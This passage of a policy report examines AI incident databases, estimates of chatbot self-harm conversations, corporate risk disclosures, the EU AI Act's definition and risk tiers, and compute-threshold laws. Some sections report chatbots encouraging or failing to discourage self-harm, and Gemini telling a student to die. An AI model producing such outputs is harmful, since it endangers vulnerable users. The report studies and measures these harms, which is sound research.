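When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the AI Incident Database contained 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor had more than six times as many incidents, although the two probably draw on many of the same news sources. One reason is that the monitor's software groups articles over a rolling four-day period, so if a newspaper reports a death in March and a lawsuit in June, the monitor may count two incidents. It also picks up articles about general trends rather than particular incidents.

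The amount of harm represented by a single entry also varies widely. Richards and colleagues cite an incident in which the streaming site Twitch temporarily banned an AI-generated sitcom over a transphobic and homophobic scene. That incident is one entry, as is Robodebt, which raised unlawful debts against 433,000 people, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022).

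In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading counts of database entries can be. They defined a harm as a conversation in which a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in an American user who has asked for support. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimated how many such conversations each one represented. It found 2 entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025, which it estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total.

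Six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individuals, and three reported safety tests in which researchers elicited bad answers. The other three each described many cases. Two of these account for almost all of the total, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The apparent sharp rise in harm between 2024 and 2025 therefore came mostly from these two entries. Even the upper figure is far below the researchers' own estimate of the harm, which they based on usage data.

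| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms those entries represent | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% |

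To get these estimates, the researchers started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all American chatbot users, which they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million a week by December 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often chatbots answered badly.

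The bottom row explains why a rate needs exposure. Somebody who saw only the entries, or only the estimated harm, would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. In fact the number of conversations tripled while the harmful share fell by almost half, so total harm rose by about two thirds. A count of entries mixes three things together:

Recorded harm = exposure × harm per use × share of harm that gets recorded

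Three changes each raise the number of recorded incidents, but they call for different responses from a regulator. More harm per use suggests that the system is getting worse, more exposure suggests that a tolerable system has spread, and a higher share of incidents recorded means only that people are looking harder.

The estimates are rough. OpenAI tested its models on conversations chosen to be "challenging", so the harmful share of ordinary conversations was probably lower in both years. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots and users resembled OpenAI's. After allowing for errors in their inputs, they estimated a 59% probability that exposure grew while the rate of harm fell, 10% that the rate rose, and 32% that the data could not show which had happened.

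Robodebt's entry does not give the number of people whose incomes the department checked, so readers cannot calculate a similar rate from it. But the department would have known that number. Exposure may often be easier to establish for a benefit system, which processes a known number of claims, than for a chatbot whose maker keeps its usage data private.

### The change after ChatGPT

If news interest follows apparent intelligence, the share of entries about ordinary systems should have fallen after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. The nearest evidence is in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026). They merged the three databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. For 1,901 of these, they could compare the incident with what the company involved told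 American investors before and after it.

The 1,901 include 796 system failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and security weaknesses. The databases recorded 92 of them in the four years from 2016 to 2019 and 378 from 2024 to September 2026, a rise from about 23 a year to about 140. In 36 of the early failures, the company had disclosed that type of risk to investors, and all 36 involved Tesla. Of the 307 later failures where the company had disclosed the risk, 165 involved Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 56 involved Tesla. Tesla's share of these failures fell sharply, although its number per year rose.

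OpenAI's rise in the rankings fits the same pattern. In May 2024 it had 20 incidents in the AI Incident Database, fewer than Tesla, Facebook, Google or Amazon. By September 2026 the merged data linked it to more incidents than any company with shares registered in the United States except Alphabet. The two rankings use different sets of records, so the comparison is rough.

Wider deployment explains part of the change. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, and a product with six times as many users will produce more incidents even if it becomes somewhat safer. News interest probably explains part of it too. In the self-harm study, the OECD monitor had 8 entries for one case in 2024 and 77 entries for three cases in 2025, or about 26 per case, which suggests that coverage grew faster than the number of identifiable cases. If the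 estimates are right, total harm from chatbots also rose, so news interest alone does not explain the increase in entries.

This evidence does not cover ordinary software, because Tesla's driver assistance is not ordinary in this report's sense and the 1,901 incidents exclude government departments, which have no shareholders to inform. A fairer test would take a random sample of entries from each year, sort the systems by how they work, and compare the trend with one from a source that does not depend on the press, such as complaints to ombudsmen.

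### What companies admit

Allmendinger and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether companies warn about harm before it happens. American securities law requires registered companies to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Two language models sorted the incidents, and the risks in 18,229 company filings, into 24 types. A human coder who checked 100 incidents agreed closely with the main model.

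For half of the incidents, 950 of the 1,901, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, in November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings had warned of that kind of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk.

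That contrast seems to fit the critics' argument, since one case involves a talking machine and the other a ranking formula. Allmendinger and colleagues argue instead that companies disclose harm when it threatens to cost them money, and the Turkish outlets had little means of making Alphabet pay. Disclosure has also improved. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although harms to society remained almost entirely absent from disclosures.

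The study can miss warnings about ordinary systems because it counted a warning only if the sentence named AI or an AI technique or system. It would not have counted a company's warning to investors about errors in its "pricing formula," for example. The attribution problem therefore also affects research meant to measure disclosure.

Companies rarely report their own incidents. Only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) appeared in a filing from the company responsible. Richards and colleagues found similar reluctance in 2025, when they examined all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 articles as official responses from the organisations responsible, but 97% were something else, such as a victim's reaction or a quotation a journalist had obtained.

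Knowing whom to blame made little difference to the response. Large technology companies had built and operated the systems in many of the incidents, yet these drew few formal responses. The loudest calls for new laws followed deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify, including fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that the victim's standing matters. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month when its AI harmed another organisation, but published a blog post when its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. These patterns are suggestive at best, because only 48 incidents in the group had any tagged response.

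### Which incidents companies must report

Voluntary databases rarely contain the information investigators need to find an incident's cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an AI agent's written reasoning, which its developer may consider too sensitive to publish. A law can compel an organisation to hand over this material, or at least to admit that something went wrong.

Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union and two American states had laws that do this for AI specifically.

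| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state's emergency services office |
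| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar group of developers | Similar events | State authorities |

The EU Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A wrongful benefit debt would not obviously qualify unless imposing it breached a law that protects fundamental rights. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, so the duty to report incidents involving them probably applies to few cases yet.

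The American state laws fit the critics' complaint well, since they ignore ordinary systems completely. But they do so because their drafters had very large disasters in mind, which is a judgment about tail risk. The European duty for high-risk systems depends on what a system is used for, so it could cover quite ordinary software if it counts as AI under the Act.

Older laws fill some of the gaps. American carmakers must report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, and aviation rules led to official investigations of both MCAS crashes. The Ethiopian investigators' report on the second crash is more than 250 pages long and identifies the faulty sensor reading that triggered MCAS. A system can therefore be thoroughly documented elsewhere even if its entry in an AI database is poor. Welfare departments have no equivalent of an air accident investigator, and nobody examined Robodebt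 as thoroughly until the royal commission, years after the government had stopped using income averaging.

The new laws will add little to what the public can see. The EU Act does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive, and neither state law requires public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues therefore expect researchers to keep depending on the news.

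## Which systems the law counts as AI, and how it ranks them by use

The EU's duty to report serious incidents can apply to ordinary software only if that software counts as AI under the AI Act. Laws written for AI usually begin with such a definition, and the duties that follow don't apply to a system outside it, however much harm the system does. If lawmakers defined AI by how intelligent a system seems, the law's scope would depend on public impressions, much as the critics claim.

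### What researchers and policy documents call AI

A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they compare the machine with a human or with an ideal, such as correct logic or the best way to reach a goal. The table paraphrases an example of each combination from Krafft and colleagues.

| | Compared with people | Compared with an ideal |
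|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Imitating the processes of human intelligence (Deutsche Telekom) | Programming that learns and adapts (Google) |
| Behaviour | Doing things that require intelligence when people do them (Alan Turing Institute) | Analysing the surroundings and acting to achieve specific goals (European Commission) |

Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019. In the first survey, 93% of the 98 researchers agreed at least somewhat that the voice assistant Siri was AI. The figure was 74% for software that compares police booking photos, 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum, 11% for an infrared camera and zero for binoculars. Eighteen researchers also wrote their own definitions, and 72% of these compared machines with an ideal. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose between ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred one that used an ideal.

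Most definitions in the policy documents, which dated from 2017 to 2019, compared machines with people instead. A cruder check gave a similar result. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' own, though that 28% is only five people. The researchers were also volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, but Krafft and colleagues repeated both surveys with people they reached through social media and professional contacts.

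How officials define AI matters because people associate different dangers with different kinds of machine. In the first survey, 83% of the researchers considered discrimination relevant to AI, 82% economic inequality, and only 42% threats to humanity's existence. Krafft and colleagues associate discrimination and inequality with systems already in use, and existential threats with hypothetical human-like ones, so defining AI as human-like directs officials' attention to existential threats.

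Everyday usage is also a poor basis for a legal definition. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Donald Michie, another early researcher, described AI in 1971 as a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. Reading printed characters was once such a problem, and licence-plate readers now do it routinely. A law that followed everyday usage would stop covering a technique just as it became common, when exposure to it was greatest.

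Krafft and colleagues recommended a definition that the OECD had adopted in 2019. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, and it makes no comparison with the human mind.

### What the EU leaves out

EU lawmakers largely followed this advice. The AI Act's definition closely matches the OECD's, as revised in 2023. It covers a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, text, a suggestion or a decision. The system must have some autonomy, but producing an output that nobody specified exactly in advance is enough. It may learn after its release, but it doesn't have to.

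The definition therefore separates AI from other software mainly by the word "infers". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the word refers mainly to how developers build a system. Developers can let the system learn from data, as a spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled, or they can encode experts' knowledge and have the software reason from it.

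Paragraphs 40 to 51 of the guidelines, which the Commission issued in July 2025, describe software that falls outside the definition.

| Kind of software | Commission's example | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | Finding every customer who bought a product last month | It only follows instructions that people wrote |
| Descriptive statistics | A chart of sales by region | It presents data without recommending anything |
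| Aids to mathematical optimisation | Sharing out a satellite's bandwidth | It makes calculations more efficient without intelligently changing how it decides |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches through possible moves | It applies set rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | A basic statistical rule could perform as well |

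The definition in the first row would exclude Universal Credit's payday rule, Robodebt's income averaging and Horizon's bookkeeping if an EU country used them, because people wrote every step of all three. These are three of the most harmful systems this report has described.

The boundary depends on where a system's rules came from, not on how intelligent the system seems. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched through possible moves in broadly the way the Commission describes, and spectators found it uncanny. The guidelines exclude a chess program of that type but include a spam filter, which few people find impressive.

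Two of the Commission's reasons come closer to the critics' complaint. The guidelines exclude some methods that can infer because they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and they treat use "in consolidated manner for many years" as a sign of this. That is the practice McCarthy complained about, now written into legal guidance. It also suits a regulator concerned with expected harm poorly, since long use usually means that more people have been exposed. The best defence is that engineers tend to understand the faults of an old method, but the Australian government used income averaging for years even though its fault was easy to understand.

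The other reason concerns simple predictors, which the Commission excludes "due to [their] performance" if a basic statistical rule could match them. Read literally, this could exempt a system because it predicts poorly. A formula with two inputs predicted reoffending at least as well as the risk score COMPAS, so a court could conclude that COMPAS is not AI but that a more accurate rival is. The Commission probably did not intend this, because all its examples are averages or similarly crude estimates that developers use as a baseline. But it set no limit on how accurate a "basic" rule can be.

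The guidelines are also inconsistent about rules written by people. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although human experts supplied the knowledge in them. Later they mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, supports the wider reading. Its list of AI types, for the bodies that will certify high-risk systems, groups expert systems with systems that use "search and optimisation", a phrase that could describe a chess program.

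These questions will remain open for some time, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

### Should the definition be wider or narrower?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, thinks the Commission excluded too much. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) responds to the first version of the guidelines, from February 2025, but the July version kept the passages it criticises.

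ICCL's most important point concerns logistic regression, the standard formula behind many credit and eligibility scores. The guidelines mention it among the methods outside the definition, but ICCL replies that they do so only when discussing software that speeds up mathematical optimisation. A regression that helps decide who gets a benefit has a different purpose, and the guidelines distinguish between making a system run better and adjusting how it makes decisions. ICCL's reading is reasonable, because the Commission's examples in that passage concern weather simulations and satellites, not people. However, an agency that wanted to avoid the Act could cite the same passage in its favour.

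ICCL also argues that the Commission contradicted the Act. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law), learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing. The Commission accepted that some methods can infer, but excluded them. ICCL calls the Commission's reference to long use "bizarre".

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had raised a related objection in a March 2022 essay for *Wired*, while the European Parliament was still discussing the Act. Some people wanted the Act to cover only "complex" machine learning, or other reasoning that people would ordinarily consider intelligent. According to a summary by the Hertie School, where Bryson teaches, she warned that this could leave systems without oversight. She also thought that a badly drawn definition might push companies and governments towards second- or third-best systems.

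The proposal that Bryson opposed would have made apparent intelligence a legal test, so it is the clearest evidence in the Act's history for the critics' second premise. Lawmakers left its wording out of the final definition. By 2025 she was satisfied with the result, calling the Act "rock-solid" in *From Definition to Regulation* (Bryson, 2025).

Others feared the definition would be too broad. Patrick Grady, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in January 2023 that the draft penalised technologies that posed no novel risks. He wanted lawmakers to name the AI methods that cause significant new problems.

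In *How VADER is your AI?*, Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) developed this argument into a test with six conditions. A definition should treat technologies equally, use clear technical terms, avoid subjective ones, exclude work from fields outside computing, exclude computing that isn't AI, and include every AI technique. The OECD's 2023 definition failed two of these conditions. It covers thermostats and steam-engine governors, since both make decisions that influence a physical environment, and it might cover a business dashboard that helps managers decide. Bezerra and colleagues concluded that the definition posed a "critical risk" of overregulation. They rated the EU's AI Act less severely, as "revision needed", although the final wording of its definition is very similar.

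Their remedy is a list of techniques that only AI systems use. The list would probably leave out logistic regression, because they want to exclude statistical methods that assume a particular formula for how the data arose, as logistic regression does. Lenders and public agencies could then easily avoid the law by using it.

A narrow definition is easier to defend by looking at the duties it triggers. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training data, for example, but a rule that officials wrote has none. That rule needs different checks, such as running it on a calendar year of real paydays before it goes live. Grady's word "novel" is also consistent with this view, because Universal Credit's payday rule posed an old risk, that of a badly designed regulation, and older law dealt with it. Someone can consistently support both a narrow definition and strong oversight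 of benefit software, as long as another law provides that oversight.

### How the Act ranks systems by use

Once a system counts as AI, how clever it seems has little effect on the legal duties that apply to it. *Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025) describes four tiers, which the table illustrates with typical uses.

| Tier | Typical use | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring by a government | Nobody may do it |
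| High risk | Deciding who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit | Risk management, data checks, records, human oversight, accuracy and security |
| Limited risk | A chatbot | The provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No specific duties |

The law therefore attaches much heavier duties to a simple statistical model that scores loan applicants than to an articulate chatbot. Ranking systems by apparent intelligence would have reversed that order. The lawmakers' ranking looks more like the views of the German public, who saw considerable risk in AI that hires people or approves loans and little in AI that talks with old people. The limited-risk tier is meant to keep machines that seem human from deceiving people, but its duties are light.

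The high-risk tier has two parts. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product. The second is a list of uses in an annex to the Act, in areas including education, employment, law enforcement, border control and essential services. The essential services category includes deciding whether people are eligible for public benefits, and whether to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Robodebt made such decisions. This use would have qualified it for the EU's high-risk tier, except that its calculation, a division by 26, is not AI.

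The Commission can add uses to the list, and Article 7 of the Act lists the factors it must consider. These include how widely people use the system, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether they can easily reverse the outcome. Weighing these factors comes close to calculating expected harm. The Commission must also consider whether the people affected depend on the result and whether they have much less power than the organisation using the system, both of which were true of the people who received Robodebt's letters.

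The tiers are only a rough guide to harm. The same duties apply whether a benefits system handles fifty claims or five million. Tomić and Štimac doubt that the Act is risk-based in the usual sense, in which regulators direct their resources to the activities where harm is most likely and most severe. They also worry that it does too little about biased data and similar problems in the lower tiers. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union acknowledges that biased tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences can restrict people's rights, but it gives those tools as an example of AI outside the high-risk tier. It allows their makers to use sensitive personal data to look for bias but does not require them to look for it.

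The European Commission says the Act imposes no duties for the "vast majority" of systems, even among those that meet the Act's definition of AI.

Some systems can also leave the high-risk tier. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
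- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's judgment.
- It prepares material for somebody else's assessment.

This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health or finances. An eligibility score would therefore usually stay in the high-risk tier.

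Simple tools will meet the four conditions more easily than advanced ones, but the exemption depends on how much a tool influences a decision. A large language model that only corrects the grammar of a caseworker's finished letter could qualify. The exemption's weakness is that developers decide whether their own systems qualify. A developer must write down its reasons before it sells or uses the system, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the written assessment. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the requirement, so inspectors can still use the database to find systems whose developers claimed the exemption.

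### Duties that started and duties that slipped

The Act also covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which developers can adapt to many different tasks. The Commission's original proposal in 2021 dealt only with uses. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). According to the briefing, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but these models by their capabilities. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies partly by a compute threshold, have extra duties.

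The table combines dates from the 2026 amendments with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of AI and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
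| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

Under the original timetable, most duties for high-risk systems and enforcement against general-purpose models would have begun on the same day in August 2026. The amendments delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, while enforcement against general-purpose models went ahead. The Commission's AI Office can already demand information from a model's developer, test the model and order changes. The highest fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

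The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to governments that were slow to set up national authorities. None of these reasons concerns how intelligent a system seems. The record supports the EU's explanation. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they had published one by October 2026, on quality management.

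Missing standards can't be the whole explanation, though, because general-purpose models had none either. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It used a code of practice instead, and the duties for these models began on time. The difference may be partly practical. A few dozen companies develop general-purpose models and one office supervises them, whereas thousands of organisations supply or use high-risk systems and 27 countries supervise them. Still, critics can fairly question why lawmakers were willing to proceed with an improvised tool for advanced models but not for benefit and hiring software.

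Three facts limit what they can conclude from the answer. First, not all high-risk systems are simple, and the delay also benefits an employer that uses an advanced chatbot to screen applicants. Second, the National Law Review warns that the postponement is not a general retreat. Third, the EU AI Office may lack the staff and money to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

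The rules for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin will be exempt unless its design changes significantly. A bank could install a credit model in November 2027 and keep using it indefinitely, and its supplier could go on selling the same model to other banks. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have only until August 2027, even if the models don't change.

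In practice, this rule favours ordinary systems over advanced ones, because organisations replace old software slowly while AI companies release new models every few months. Its stated purpose is to give developers time and legal certainty, so it could not cover old systems even if nobody thought them harmless or too dull to regulate.

The amendments also widened the gap in supervision by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect offices, seal records and impose daily penalties. The European Union justifies the Office's role over the platforms by their reach and their potential for "complex and large societal harms", which is an argument about exposure and size. National authorities, which some governments were late in creating,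 will supervise most software used for benefits and hiring.

### One benefit decision, three programs

We can test the law with an invented example in which the program changes but the harm stays the same. Researchers have not yet tested public opinion this way. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 applications a year for a hardship grant and can choose among three programs, each of which would wrongly refuse 2,000 people. No official takes part in individual decisions under any of the programs.

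The first program applies a fixed rule that officials wrote. It pays anyone with an income below €900 a month.

The second is a logistic regression. The agency gives a computer 50,000 past decisions, and the computer finds the weights that best reproduce them. Here *e* is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

z = 1.5 − (0.002 × monthly income) + (0.6 × number of children)

Chance of approval = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

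For a parent with one child and €1,000 a month, z is 0.1 and the chance is 52%. The program pays anyone above 50%, so the parent gets the grant. An applicant with the same income but no children has a z of −0.5 and a chance of 38%, so does not get it.

The third program is a neural network that learns from the same decisions. But it passes each application through several layers of calculations with thousands of weights, and nobody can easily say what each weight does.

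The table gives the likely treatment of each program under three sets of rules. The Canadian column assumes that a Canadian federal department runs the program.

| Program | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Probably not AI (disputed if it works like an expert system) | Covered | Covered |
| Logistic regression | Probably AI and high-risk (disputed) | Covered | Covered |
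| Neural network | AI and high-risk | Covered | Covered |

The neural network clearly counts as AI under the AI Act because it learned from data, and the Act lists deciding who gets a benefit as a high-risk use. Because the network profiles applicants, the agency can't use the Article 6(3) exemption.

The regression also learned from data, so it should count as AI if ICCL is right. An agency could reply that people have used logistic regression for decades and that the Commission named it among the excluded methods. ICCL has the better argument, but no court has ruled on it. The fixed rule does not count as AI. If the agency built it as an expert system, with software that draws conclusions from hundreds of encoded regulations, the guidelines would support either answer.

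Suppose a committee of officials chose the weights 1.5, 0.002 and 0.6 without using a computer. The agency would pay and refuse exactly the same people as with the regression, and the formula would look just as clever to an applicant. But because people wrote the rule, the agency would probably have no duties under the Act. The legal boundary therefore depends on how the rule was made, not on apparent intelligence or harm. This gives a cautious agency a reason to choose the fixed rule or the committee's formula, even if a program that learned from data would make fewer mistakes.

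Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and does not mention AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a grant clearly qualifies, so Article 22 covers all three programs. European data protection authorities have used speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of an automated decision, though issuing one only requires comparing the car's speed with the limit.

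Disputes about Article 22 concern the role people play in a decision. An agency might have an official approve each result and argue that the decision is no longer fully automated. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score, if the lender relied heavily on that score. The ruling did not depend on how sophisticated the score was. It is still unclear how much thought an official must give to a case before Article 22 stops applying.

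Coverage also does not guarantee much protection. A country can authorise automated decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards, and Germany lets its benefit agencies fully automate decisions when nothing in a case requires an official's attention. Where Article 22 gives people a right to human review, the review may not help if the rule itself is bad. An official who checked Danielle Johnson's payments by hand would have applied the same regulations and reached the same result.

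Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making depends least on the type of technology. The Treasury Board, which manages the federal government, issued the directive, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, and its definition includes rules-based systems, regression and neural networks. Because assisting an official is enough, departments have little room to argue that a system is exempt because a person was involved.

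Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four levels, based on how seriously it could affect people's rights, health or finances and how reversible the effects would be. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Our three programs would get similar scores for their effects on applicants, but the neural network might score somewhat higher overall because the questionnaire adds points if a system is hard to explain. Real complexity therefore counts to a limited extent, which is reasonable because applicants find it harder to challenge a decision nobody can explain.

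Canada's directive does not bind provincial governments, which run many welfare programmes, or private companies. When it took effect, it also excluded systems from before April 2020. The EU likewise exempted older systems at first.

California has taken a similar approach to private companies. In 2025, its privacy regulator adopted rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act for technology that uses computation to replace human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. The rules exempt calculators, databases and spreadsheets, but only if these do not replace a human decision. This addresses the New York agency's worry about its spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet that adds up a manager's expenses is exempt unless it is also used to replace a human decision, such as by rejecting loan applicants without anybody looking at them.

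The rules would not apply to the grant in the example, because they cover businesses, not welfare agencies. A lender that used any of the three programs to approve or refuse loans would have to tell applicants beforehand, explain the decision if asked, and let them opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a person instead. The final rules are narrower than earlier drafts, which would also have covered some software that only helps a person decide. A lender can now avoid the rules by having an employee who understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it. Companies that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

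## Thresholds based on computing power, and the case for watching advanced systems more closely

The EU's AI Act classifies most systems by what people use them for, but it identifies the most powerful general-purpose models partly by the computing power used to train them. California and New York have based entire laws on this kind of threshold, which simple software such as a payday rule or a bookkeeping program will never reach. The critics are right about these laws if lawmakers chose the thresholds because advanced systems seem clever, but the laws may be a sensible response to expected harm if advanced systems could do far more damage than ordinary ones.

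### Counting training operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, comparing its prediction with the real text, and slightly adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. All of this is done through multiplication and addition, and each multiplication or addition is one training operation. Engineers call it a floating-point operation, or FLOP, after the format computers use to store numbers with decimal places.

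For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments.

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and a model with twice as many parameters would exceed it.

Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of their top speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁵ operations after 29 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ after 289 days.

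Outsiders usually have to guess these inputs, because companies seldom publish them. The count is also less exact than it looks, because each operation counts once whatever its precision, even though chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Most developers continue training a model after it has learned from text, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. California's law counts this later training too.

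### Three laws and their duties

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, for instance because it performs very well or has many business users. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

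California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

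These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each model they release. They must also give the state confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. They must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and each violation can cost a company up to $1 million, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Developers that exceed the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold have to publish only a high-level transparency report.

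The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced the cost test with a revenue test and brought the law close to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the New York law lacks the whistleblower protections that most similar frameworks contain. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models.

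| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue | No test | More than $500 million for the main duties | More than $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, prevent theft | Publish a risk framework and a report on each model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
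| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The duties California places on AI developers are lighter than they sound. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. New York City's law on hiring software does require an outside audit, though it is poorly enforced. On paper, a simple program that ranks job applicants in New York can face a stricter check than a leading AI model in California.

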